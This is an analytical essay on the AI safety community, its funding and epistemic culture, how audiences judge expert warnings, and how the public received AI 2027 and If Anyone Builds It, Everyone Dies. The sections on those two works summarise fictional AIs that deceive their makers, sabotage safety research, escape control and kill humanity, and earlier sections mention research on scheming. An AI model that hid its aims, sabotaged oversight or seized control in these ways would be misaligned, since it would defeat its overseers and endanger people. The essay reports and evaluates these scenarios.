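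Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. At first they mostly recommended cheap medical aid for poor countries, such as mosquito nets. Some of them then argued that preventing human extinction would do even more good, because it would also protect everyone who might live later. Philosophers call this concern for the distant future longtermism. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with turning the philosophers' worries into five engineering problems, such as how to keep a system from gaming the measure used to score it. Researchers could work on these problems without holding any view about extinction, which probably helped the subject spread.

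In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety community as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides on a career in reducing the danger, takes a job building language models, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. They examined forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that these activities reinforce one another. For example, a forecast that AGI is near gives people a reason to change career, and some of those who do then write more papers and forecasts.

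A small group of donors pays for much of this work. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article is critical of the foundation's influence, though Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has hired people from AI companies and from organisations tied to effective altruism.

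Members also review much of one another's work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities told him they avoided the usual journals and conferences because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which seems long to someone who expects AGI within two years. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn of a monoculture. It proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can check claims that members now accept largely on trust and reputation.

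A paper quoted in Transformer describes a possible case of the problem in research on "scheming", where an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it. It compares this research with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. People who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into ambiguous gestures, and people who fear rogue AI could make the same mistake with ambiguous outputs, especially when a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers. The paper treats scheming as a serious concern and calls for better experiments.

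The community's money also reached government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy largely funded, was paying AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Other donors had long paid for science fellows in Washington, and Horizon's fellowships aren't evidence that anyone changed a law. But a legislator who consulted a fellow, a think tank and a non-profit could have heard from three sources funded by the same donor.

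Academics helped create this isolation. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most of them dismissed the field as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Researchers unwelcome at universities built their own institutions, and their distance from universities then became another reason to distrust them.

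### Robes at the door

Saphra's comparison already had a long history. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski developed it in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk to web developers in Zagreb subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He asked his audience to imagine visitors in odd robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years, and whose case still seems flawless after an hour. If you take what Cegłowski calls the inside view, you judge the argument on its merits and join them. If you take the outside view, you notice the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison, and conclude that they are a cult.

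Cegłowski thought belief in superintelligence looked bad from outside. Its adherents expected an all-powerful being that would either save or destroy everyone, said there was no time to lose, and needed money. He counted four ways they hoped to live forever. He also thought the community rewarded outlandish ideas because it saw following an argument to a bizarre conclusion as courageous.

He also distrusted his own reaction. When he was younger, late-night radio programmes had convinced him that a UFO was about to abduct him, and AI scenarios gave him the same feeling. He cited an essay by Scott Alexander, a favourite writer among rationalists, who had once believed a series of crank histories that contradicted one another. If a skilful arguer can convince you of anything, being convinced is weak evidence that the conclusion is true.

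The outside view works for UFO cults because many groups have predicted that aliens would arrive, and all of them have been wrong. It is harder to apply to AI risk warnings, which resemble both the announcements of doomsday sects and astronomers' warnings about asteroids. Cegłowski himself began with the physicists of 1945 who asked whether an atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. Their fear was as strange as anything in the AI debate, and they dealt with it on its merits, by calculation. He argued that they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody understands minds. That is an equally good reason to doubt confident predictions of catastrophe and of safety.

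Cegłowski also argued about the substance. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to defeat the emus in the 1930s. These examples show that intelligence doesn't guarantee victory in a particular contest, but people generally decide what happens to cats and emus. He had a better point when he called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", because nobody could test it by experiment. This was largely true in 2016, though the attack on Hugging Face has since given researchers some evidence to examine.

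PauseAI rejects the accusation that people who warn about AI are a cult, saying that they belong to many organisations and have no single leader, rituals or dogma. It admits that LessWrong posts can read like a foreign language. It also rejects the accusation that the industry invented the danger, saying that AI companies were almost completely silent about it until May 2023. This is an overstatement, because Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The reply about dogma is better supported, because some members of the community want to ban the most advanced AI while others help to build it, and their estimates of the danger differ enormously.

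The main reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Logicians call the assumption that it does the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure while dreaming of a snake biting its tail, but chemists accept the ring because of their experiments. The worry about AI is also older than either community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" came nearer as machines grew more capable. In *Book Review* (2019), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist sympathetic to the rationalists, wanted critics to follow the example of the journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote a book about them and felt that he had to understand complicated arguments, and repeat them correctly, before attacking them.

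This defence works for people who examine the argument. Most listeners can't, so they rely on what the speakers tell them, and for them it does matter who the speakers are and how they came to their view.

### Seven ideologies

Timnit Gebru, whose institute DAIR had criticised the open letters, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a historical case against the messengers. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, which according to DAIR's *TESCREAL* stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to improve human bodies and minds, and Extropians were an early transhumanist group. Singularitarians expect superintelligence and want to bring about a good version of it. Cosmists hope people will spread into space.

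Gebru and Torres argue that the effort to build AGI grew out of the twentieth-century eugenics movement, whose supporters wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises their view that the eugenicists' racism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members use words such as "safety" to avoid accountability. Other scholars have taken up the idea, including in *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses it to discuss racism against Black people and adds that AI companies design their safety frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation.

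Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, points out that Nick Bostrom's influential definition of existential risk includes, besides extinction, a future in which people survive but never reach technological maturity or never spread beyond the Earth. Someone who supports "reducing existential risk" because they don't want everyone to die may therefore be backing a programme they would reject if they knew what it included.

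But the claim that AI could kill everyone doesn't depend on colonising space or improving the species. The acronym also groups "accelerationists", who want AGI built as fast as possible, with people who want nobody to build it. Torres considers this fair because accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Yet the two groups disagree about whether the next systems will be safe, which is the question a listener needs help with.

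### Bankman-Fried and the charge of feeding the hype

Effective altruism became notorious through one donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 he committed large sums to the movement through the Future Fund. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the fund's grants increased the community's influence on how outsiders thought about AI. The fund also offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, and a year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

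His crimes reflect on the community's judgement. People who prided themselves on estimating risks had relied heavily on a man who was stealing from his customers, and some had promoted him as a model. That is a reason to be wary when they vouch for one of their own, but it isn't evidence about the risks of AI.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models, argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (March 2026) that "doomers" had harmed their own cause by insisting that AGI was imminent. He wrote that this had given AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and led the White House to think the technology vital to national survival. The historian Lee Vinsel calls criticism that spreads a company's inflated claims "criti-hype". Marcus also quoted the writer Casey Mock, who thought the doomers treated officials as game pieces that would respond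 sensibly to a careful argument. Marcus still wants society to work much harder on AI safety, even if AGI is ten or twenty years away.

He offers a plausible sequence of events but little evidence that the warnings caused it. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, as Swoboda and colleagues argued about the earlier investment boom, and armed forces would probably want useful software regardless of predictions about extinction. Still, his account would explain how an official who hears that AI is immensely powerful and might escape control can accept the first claim and ignore the second.

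### The same scientist, two verdicts

In a study published in 2011, Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman investigated how people decide which scientists to believe. They asked Americans to imagine a friend who wanted to know whether a book's author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The author had a doctorate from a major university, a post at another, and membership of the National Academy of Sciences, according to *Why 'scientific consensus' fails to persuade* (2010). The researchers kept these credentials the same but showed some participants an author who thought a risk was high and others an author who thought it was low.

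The researchers had also sorted participants by their values. "Egalitarian communitarians" favour equality and collective responsibility, while "hierarchical individualists" respect traditional authority and dislike interference with individual choices. According to The Journalist's Resource, 88 per cent of egalitarian communitarians considered the author an expert when he wrote that global warming was a high risk, and 86 per cent of hierarchical individualists considered him one when he wrote that the risk was low. For a scientist who considered it very risky to let people carry concealed handguns, the figures were 80 per cent of egalitarian communitarians and only 23 per cent of hierarchical individualists.

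Kahan told UPI (2010) that people on both sides of disputes about science respected scientists, but tended to recognise as experts the ones who agreed with them. Some of this is reasonable, since a patient who already knows that smoking causes cancer should think less of a doctor who denies it. But people who judge experts by whether they agree with them can't easily learn from experts that their own views are wrong.

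The experiment did not cover AI. Americans had argued about guns and the climate for decades, and a person's opinions on both had come to signal which side they were on. But the label "effective altruist" could signal a side only to people who knew the label.

### Who has heard of effective altruism?

Very few Americans have heard of effective altruism. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. It estimated that 12 per cent would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 per cent also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. So they asked people who claimed to understand the term "effective altruism" to explain it. On a generous reading of the answers, 1 to 2 per cent of adults had really heard of it, and on a strict reading less than 1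 per cent. Respondents claimed to have heard of Bostrom and of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, about as often as they did a made-up person.

The FTX scandal seems to have had little effect on how many people have heard of effective altruism. An October 2023 estimate, reported on The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of readings from the movement's forum, put the share at 3 per cent on a looser test and about 1 per cent on a stricter one. Polls going back to May 2022, before FTX failed, had shown no dramatic rise. In 2025 more Americans said they had heard of Bankman-Fried (20 per cent) or FTX (16 per cent) than of effective altruism.

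Among those who knew the movement, 65 to 70 per cent viewed it favourably and 20 to 28 per cent unfavourably. People who had heard of FTX rated the movement lower. These figures are rough because only 1 or 2 per cent of the 5,600 respondents, about 50 to 110 people, knew the movement. When the researchers described it to people who hadn't heard of it, 57 per cent responded positively and 7 per cent negatively, though the description began with evidence and charity and mentioned AI only at the end.

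Hardly anyone knows the label "effective altruist", so it can't explain why most of the public ignores the warning. It may better explain why editors, academics and officials dismiss the warning, because Rethink Priorities found more awareness of the label among people with higher incomes and more education, and among graduates of several top-ranked universities. The wider public is more likely to connect the warning with an AI company, since 62 per cent had heard of OpenAI. Most listeners would therefore suspect first that the speaker is selling something.

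### What ten endorsements are worth

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that ordinary citizens can judge which scientists to trust without understanding the science. It attributes their failures to irresponsible media, social circles divided by party, and the cultural habit that Kahan studied.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a reader might give a warning about AI a 1 per cent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. An expert then endorses it, and the reader thinks experts like her are twice as likely to endorse such warnings when they are right as when they are wrong. The odds become 2 to 99, or about 2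 per cent.

If ten experts endorse the warning and their judgments are independent, you can multiply the odds that it is right by two for each expert. Their judgments are independent if, once you know whether the warning is right, hearing one expert's answer doesn't help you guess another's. If they all took their view from the same person without checking it, you can multiply only once.

| Ten endorsements | Combined ratio | Chance the warning is right |
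|---|---|---|
| Ten independent judgments | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 91% |
| Ten people, but only three separate judgments | 2³ = 8 | 7.5% |
| Ten people repeating one judgment | 2 | 2% |
| Ten people who would say the same either way | 1 | 1% |

The 91 per cent figure is unreliable, because no ten experts on AI are fully independent, and nobody has measured how much more often they endorse true warnings than false ones. If the ratio for each expert were 1.1 instead of 2, ten independent endorsements would raise the chance only to about 2.6 per cent. The table does show that the chance depends heavily on where the speakers got their opinions, which can't be learned from a list of names.

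People in the same network may still have reached their views independently. Virologists share teachers, grants and conferences, but each may have examined the evidence before agreeing with the rest. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their reputations before the AI safety community existed and came to the worry late, so their views are stronger evidence than those of two people trained by the same programme to work on the danger. They are weaker evidence than the views of two strangers would be, because Hinton and Bengio know each other and have heard the community's arguments. The same reasoning applies to the claims of coordination that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026, since people can reach a conclusion separately and then organise the spread of a warning.

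The last row of the table describes a witness whose interests fully determine what he says. If a chief executive would call his product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, his statement should not change your estimate of how dangerous it is. The same goes for reassurance from a company scientist whose employer expects it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. If so, a published warning from inside such a company is stronger evidence than published optimism.

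### People who kept quiet

Jeff Clune recalled that admitting worry was once dangerous for a career, which fits what Krueger and Saphra said about academics. Silence of this kind can make worry look rarer than it is, because outsiders hear only from the researchers who speak publicly. Suppose that 40 of 100 researchers are worried, that half of the other 60 say publicly that they aren't, and that fear of ridicule leaves only a tenth of the worried willing to speak. Outsiders would hear from 30 calm researchers and 4 worried ones, and would conclude that about 12 per cent were worried. If the ridicule stopped and half of each group spoke, the apparent share would rise to 40 per cent without anyone having changed their mind. This may explain some of the sudden alarm of 2023.

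Fear of speaking out also affects how to read a list of signatures. Suppose organisers ask 100 researchers to sign a statement, and each has a 20 per cent chance of signing if the danger is real and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. If ten sign, that is the number to expect if there is no danger, and it is about 39 times likelier in that case than if the danger is real. This assumes that the other 90 felt free to sign. If most of them would have stayed silent whatever they believed, you can learn almost nothing from their silence.

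Pressure can also silence people who doubt the risk. An employee of an organisation funded to fight AI risk who concludes that the danger is small has a reason to keep quiet, and may leave for another job. Such departures could partly explain Field's finding that researchers who know AI safety terms worry more.

Ridicule also changes which worried people outsiders hear from. The four in the example would probably be those with the least to lose, such as a famous professor near retirement, a self-taught writer with no academic career to protect, or a member of a community that admires strange conclusions. Outsiders would see something like Cegłowski's robes and wouldn't hear from the worried researchers with ordinary careers.

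A warning is good evidence of sincerity when giving it puts the speaker at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage has shrunk. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to MATS, a leading training programme for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. A young researcher who expresses alarm today may be improving her chances of a job, so her alarm is weaker evidence of sincerity than it would have been ten years ago.

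## AI 2027 and If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: a scenario and a book for the public

In 2025, effective altruists and rationalists, groups most Americans have never heard of, wrote two works for the general public. In April, five forecasters and writers published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the near future, online. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Researchers who warn of a danger usually write in ranges and conditionals, but these seven people chose to write vividly and accepted the risk that readers would take their work for fiction.

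### A story with dates

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, in which he predicted export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Lifland ranks first on a long-running forecasting leaderboard. Alexander, the blogger who wrote about absurdity and about the man who rejects evolution, volunteered to make the text enjoyable to read.

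AI 2027 opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 its system Agent-1 helps it improve its methods 50 per cent faster. China steals the next version in February 2027. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which writes code better than any person. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking at about fifty times human speed, so each copy does about a year of human thinking every week.

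Agent-4 does not share its makers' goals. Its training rewarded success at hard tasks, but rewarded honesty only where somebody could check the answers. It starts to design a successor that will be loyal to itself. Agent-3, which is supposed to supervise it, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. In October someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. *AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and within a few years the AI kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control, though only a few hold power.

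The five writers said they were aiming for predictive accuracy and were not recommending either ending. They thought most claims about the future of AI were too vague to check. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, collected comments from more than 100 people, and offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

AI 2027 also anticipates readers who will find it laughable. In the story's May 2027, most politicians, academics and journalists underestimate the pace of progress, partly because superintelligence "sounds like science fiction". By October, things that sound like science fiction keep happening. Sceptical readers therefore meet sceptical characters who turn out to be wrong. But those characters are wrong because the writers decided they would be, and Yudkowsky once made the same objection to people who reason from *The Terminator*.

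Even the year in the title misled people. In the writers' forecasts, 2027 was the single most likely year for superhuman AI to arrive, but they didn't think it more likely than not to arrive by then. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance and each later year 10 per cent. Her most likely year is 2027, but she doesn't reach even odds until 2030. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The writers added a clarification to the scenario in November 2025, seven months after it had spread under the shorter title.

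### A title without a "might"

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. The claim in their book is slightly narrower than its title. They expect everyone on Earth to die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and knowledge like today's, and they want governments to agree on a worldwide ban and enforce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can reward a system for behaving well but can't choose what it ends up wanting. They compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Their descendants invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy, because evolution had given them a liking for the taste rather than the energy. A system trained to be helpful might similarly come to want something that went along with helpfulness during training, and nobody could know in advance what that would be. A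 capable enough system would use the world's resources to get what it wanted and leave nothing for people.

The middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a story about a company called Galvanic, which trains an AI called Sable. Sable escapes, earns money and recruits human helpers. It then releases a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments, so they supply it with more and more computers. Eventually Sable becomes intelligent enough that it no longer needs anybody.

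Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as only one way events could go. They compare the problem of prediction to dropping an ice cube into a glass of hot water, where anyone can foresee that the ice will melt but nobody can foresee the path of each molecule. They think human extinction is similarly easy to predict, even though the steps leading to it are not.

### Persuaded and unpersuaded readers

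The scenario soon reached influential readers. Yoshua Bengio recommended it, adding that nobody has a crystal ball, and in May 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommended reading it both as a forecast by a team with good credentials and as speculative fiction from a milieu whose expectations the reviewer called "quasi-religious". Others saw it mostly as fiction. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to him grounded in scientific evidence. Gary Marcus told the BBC that he was glad such a vivid document made people think, but considered the outcome extremely unlikely any time soon.

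The book became a bestseller and divided its readers in much the same way. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, praised it as a clear and compelling account of the danger. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote an endorsement even though he doubted that AI was on course to wipe people out. He conceded that his doubt might be a failure of imagination and thought the proposed safeguards deserved serious consideration. Jacob Aron, in *New Scientist*, found the arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed, and thought superintelligence belonged in science fiction.

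Two reviewers who already took the danger seriously had more specific complaints. Alexander thought the story of Sable sounded like needlessly dramatic science fiction, though he agreed with much of the argument around it. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the book relies on AI becoming overwhelmingly powerful in a sudden jump. If progress is gradual, engineers can study the failures of weaker systems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that lessons from systems too weak to defeat humanity may not hold for the first one that is strong enough.

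Collier's objection bears on whether the warning is true, because it disputes a step in the argument that evidence could support or weaken. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a failure of a system that people could still contain and study. Alexander's complaint is only about whether people will believe the warning, since taking Sable out of the book would not change the case for or against its conclusion.

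### The price of detail

Each detail that makes a story more vivid also makes it less probable as a whole, as the ten-step example above showed. Psychologists call the reason the conjunction rule: two things can't both happen more often than either of them happens. For two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

People break this rule easily, even when forecasting is their job. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a conference on forecasting. They asked some how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high (0.47 against 0.14 per cent), although an invasion followed by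 a break can't be more likely than a break alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

The worse ending of *AI 2027* requires roughly five things to happen: AI takes over programming, this speeds up research enormously, the resulting system has goals of its own, its overseers fail to stop it, and it is both willing and able to kill everyone. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 90 per cent per step the result is 59 per cent, and at 60 per cent it is 8 per cent, so small disagreements about the steps lead to large ones about the ending. These figures leave out details such as the month of each event, China's theft of an AI model and the leaked memo, and the chance that everything happens exactly as *AI 2027* describes is practically zero.

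They agree. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI risk research, Lifland says that a vague statement is more likely to be true but that writing out the details produces specific hypotheses. He says the team therefore tried to be as plausible as possible at its chosen level of detail. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, which covers law and national security, that the scenario was one of many possible futures, the one that seemed most likely to his team, and that the real future would probably differ from it in many ways.

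This reply is sound, because people who fear a disaster don't need any particular story to come true. If there were twenty separate routes to it, each with a 2 per cent chance, the total would be 40 per cent, even though each story would probably be wrong. But a reader gets only one route, or two that are identical until October 2027. The reply works only if the other routes exist, and a reader can't learn that from a story about one of them.

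Critics can also misuse the rule. Yudkowsky named the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which a critic divides a claim into many steps, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them until the claim looks absurd. The mistake is forgetting that later steps may be much more likely if the earlier ones happen. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI research is easy to automate. If it is, each of five steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening, and if it isn't, each has a 25 per cent chance. Taken separately, each step has a 60 per cent chance, and multiplying these gives about 8 per cent (0.6⁵). The correct probability that all five happen is about 39 per cent, nearly all of it from the case where research is easy to automate.

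All the inputs to both calculations are invented, so neither measures how dangerous AI is, but they show where Yudkowsky and Soares's ice cube analogy needs support. We can predict that ice will melt without tracking its molecules because physicists have measured what heat does to ice, and the result is the same whatever path each molecule takes. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so the claim that nearly all paths lead to extinction has to rest on the argument about training.

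### Marking their own work

One advantage of a dated story over a cautious essay is that anyone can check it. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario. For each numerical prediction, they compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. Overall, real progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

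| Prediction for 2025 graded by the AI Futures Project | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a standard test of programming, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | by October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The prediction for the programming score was the most clearly wrong. The score rose by 2.5 points from 72 per cent, instead of the predicted 13. The predictions without numbers were more accurate. Programming agents started to work more like employees, and assistants struggled to find users, though Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that some of their correct statements were already true when they published them.

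The total depends on how one averages. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, and if each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75 per cent instead of 65. The original scenario also contained an error, because the curve on its graph of how long a programming task AI could handle did not match the team's own model. Progress ran at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical curve from the model.

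In many of the model's runs, each doubling of task length took 10 per cent less time than the one before, a questionable feature that a blogger known as titotal criticised in June 2025. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. Those runs therefore reach tasks of infinite length within four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by members of the same team, concedes that people disagree strongly about how far such a trend accelerates, and that forecasts vary vastly as a result. The team now relies more on estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

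In that update, from August 2026, they put the pace at roughly 70 to 90 per cent. This looks like a faster year, but they had also removed older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had missed badly. They counted the China section as a miss because they knew of no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects. In November the AI Futures Project subtitled its next update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

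These grades are good evidence that the team understood the near future of the industry better than people who dismissed the scenario as a thriller, but much weaker evidence about the ending. The team wrote the chapters on 2025 and 2026 mostly by extending existing trends, and warned that what followed was far less certain. Revenue of $20 billion is not evidence of whether a future Agent-4 would deceive its makers. The team also graded its own predictions, although it published its method and a spreadsheet for others to check.

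The AI 2027 writers say their largest error was about public opinion. In the scenario, 20 per cent of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem by October 2027. The survey they chose to track this had shown no change by August 2026, though they believed AI had become more prominent.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares presented the book at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes answering objections that Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, had gathered from colleagues, and another 13 taking questions from the audience. About 180 people came, and 89 anonymously answered the same questions before and after the event. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

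Participants chose one of seven ranges for the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer moved up one range, from 40–60 to 60–80 per cent, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50 to 70. The average rose less, from 50.5 to 56.9. Of the 89 participants, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

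| Earlier familiarity with the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining participant had heard nothing about the subject before.)

Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections. But the fall among the experts amounts to two people, and the other eight may not have moved because they already knew the arguments. Before the talk, people with little knowledge of the subject gave about the same estimates as people who knew it well. Afterward, the newcomers were more worried than people who had been reading about the subject for years, and their confidence in their answers had also risen the most. If they had only been catching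 up on what the others knew, they should have stayed near the others' level. An hour with a skilled speaker seems to have influenced them more than long familiarity with the arguments had influenced the rest.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, so it doesn't represent the public. Even before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk. People may have felt some pressure to give the expected answer, and nobody asked them again a month later. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study.

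### Extinction in a single line

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans and found that those about jobs did best and those about extinction did worst, which seems to contradict the Harvard result. They also criticise both 2025 works. They think the book's title gets attention but then sets off people's defences against thoughts of death, and that *AI 2027* feels unrealistic because most people have no intuition for exponential growth. They add that readers who already work on AI safety are probably unusual in being able to hear such a message and act on it.

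Their own results count against the first explanation. One of the six themes was weapons of mass destruction, and those messages did modestly well even though they also remind people of death. The stories that affected focus groups most strongly were about teenagers who had killed themselves. People evidently will listen to messages about death, at least when they can picture who might die and how.

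Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower its average. This happened to mental health, because of a message about an AI therapist that left someone unsure what was real. Without that message, people picked the theme as most compelling about as often as least compelling. Better wording might also have helped the extinction theme, but that theme came last or second to last in most groups of respondents, which makes unlucky wording a less likely explanation.

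The surveys in five countries help explain why the other themes did well. In them, 57 per cent of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships between people, even though they ranked AI itself low among the world's problems. Only 31 per cent were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that most people connect AI with a wider feeling that life is becoming less secure and that the people in charge don't care, rather than seeing it as a separate problem. Of the respondents, 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests in mind and 33 per cent thought they did.

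Internet search data support the same conclusion, though more weakly. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, but their volume stayed very low. A smaller peak in August 2025 came during a far larger surge of searches about AI and suicide, and was probably a by-product of it. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that search data are volatile and don't predict whether people will stay interested.

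Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners, and they wanted to know what would produce political pressure. They don't doubt the danger of extinction, but they hope that laws passed because of present harms, such as compulsory testing, independent audits and liability for damage, will also protect people from a catastrophe. They admit that the plan could stall at something as modest as age limits for chatbots. Richards and colleagues, who are critics of talk about extinction, made a similar argument in 2023.

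### Believing and acting

The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. At Harvard, people who were already interested listened for an hour and then revised a probability estimate. In the message test, people with no particular interest compared four short messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to sign a petition or contact a representative. Someone can decide that extinction is more likely than she thought and still do nothing because she can't see what a petition would change. Many people also campaign for better schools without estimating any probability.

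Neither study measured whether people took action. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether anyone in the audience later wrote to a senator, and Trippenbach and colleagues recorded what people thought would move them to act, which may differ from what does. People in their focus groups worried a great deal about jobs but rarely connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The jobs theme, which scored highest in the test, may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

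A vivid warning can influence policy without moving the public if it reaches a few influential people. Vance had read AI 2027 within weeks of its publication, when almost nobody was searching for "AI extinction". According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

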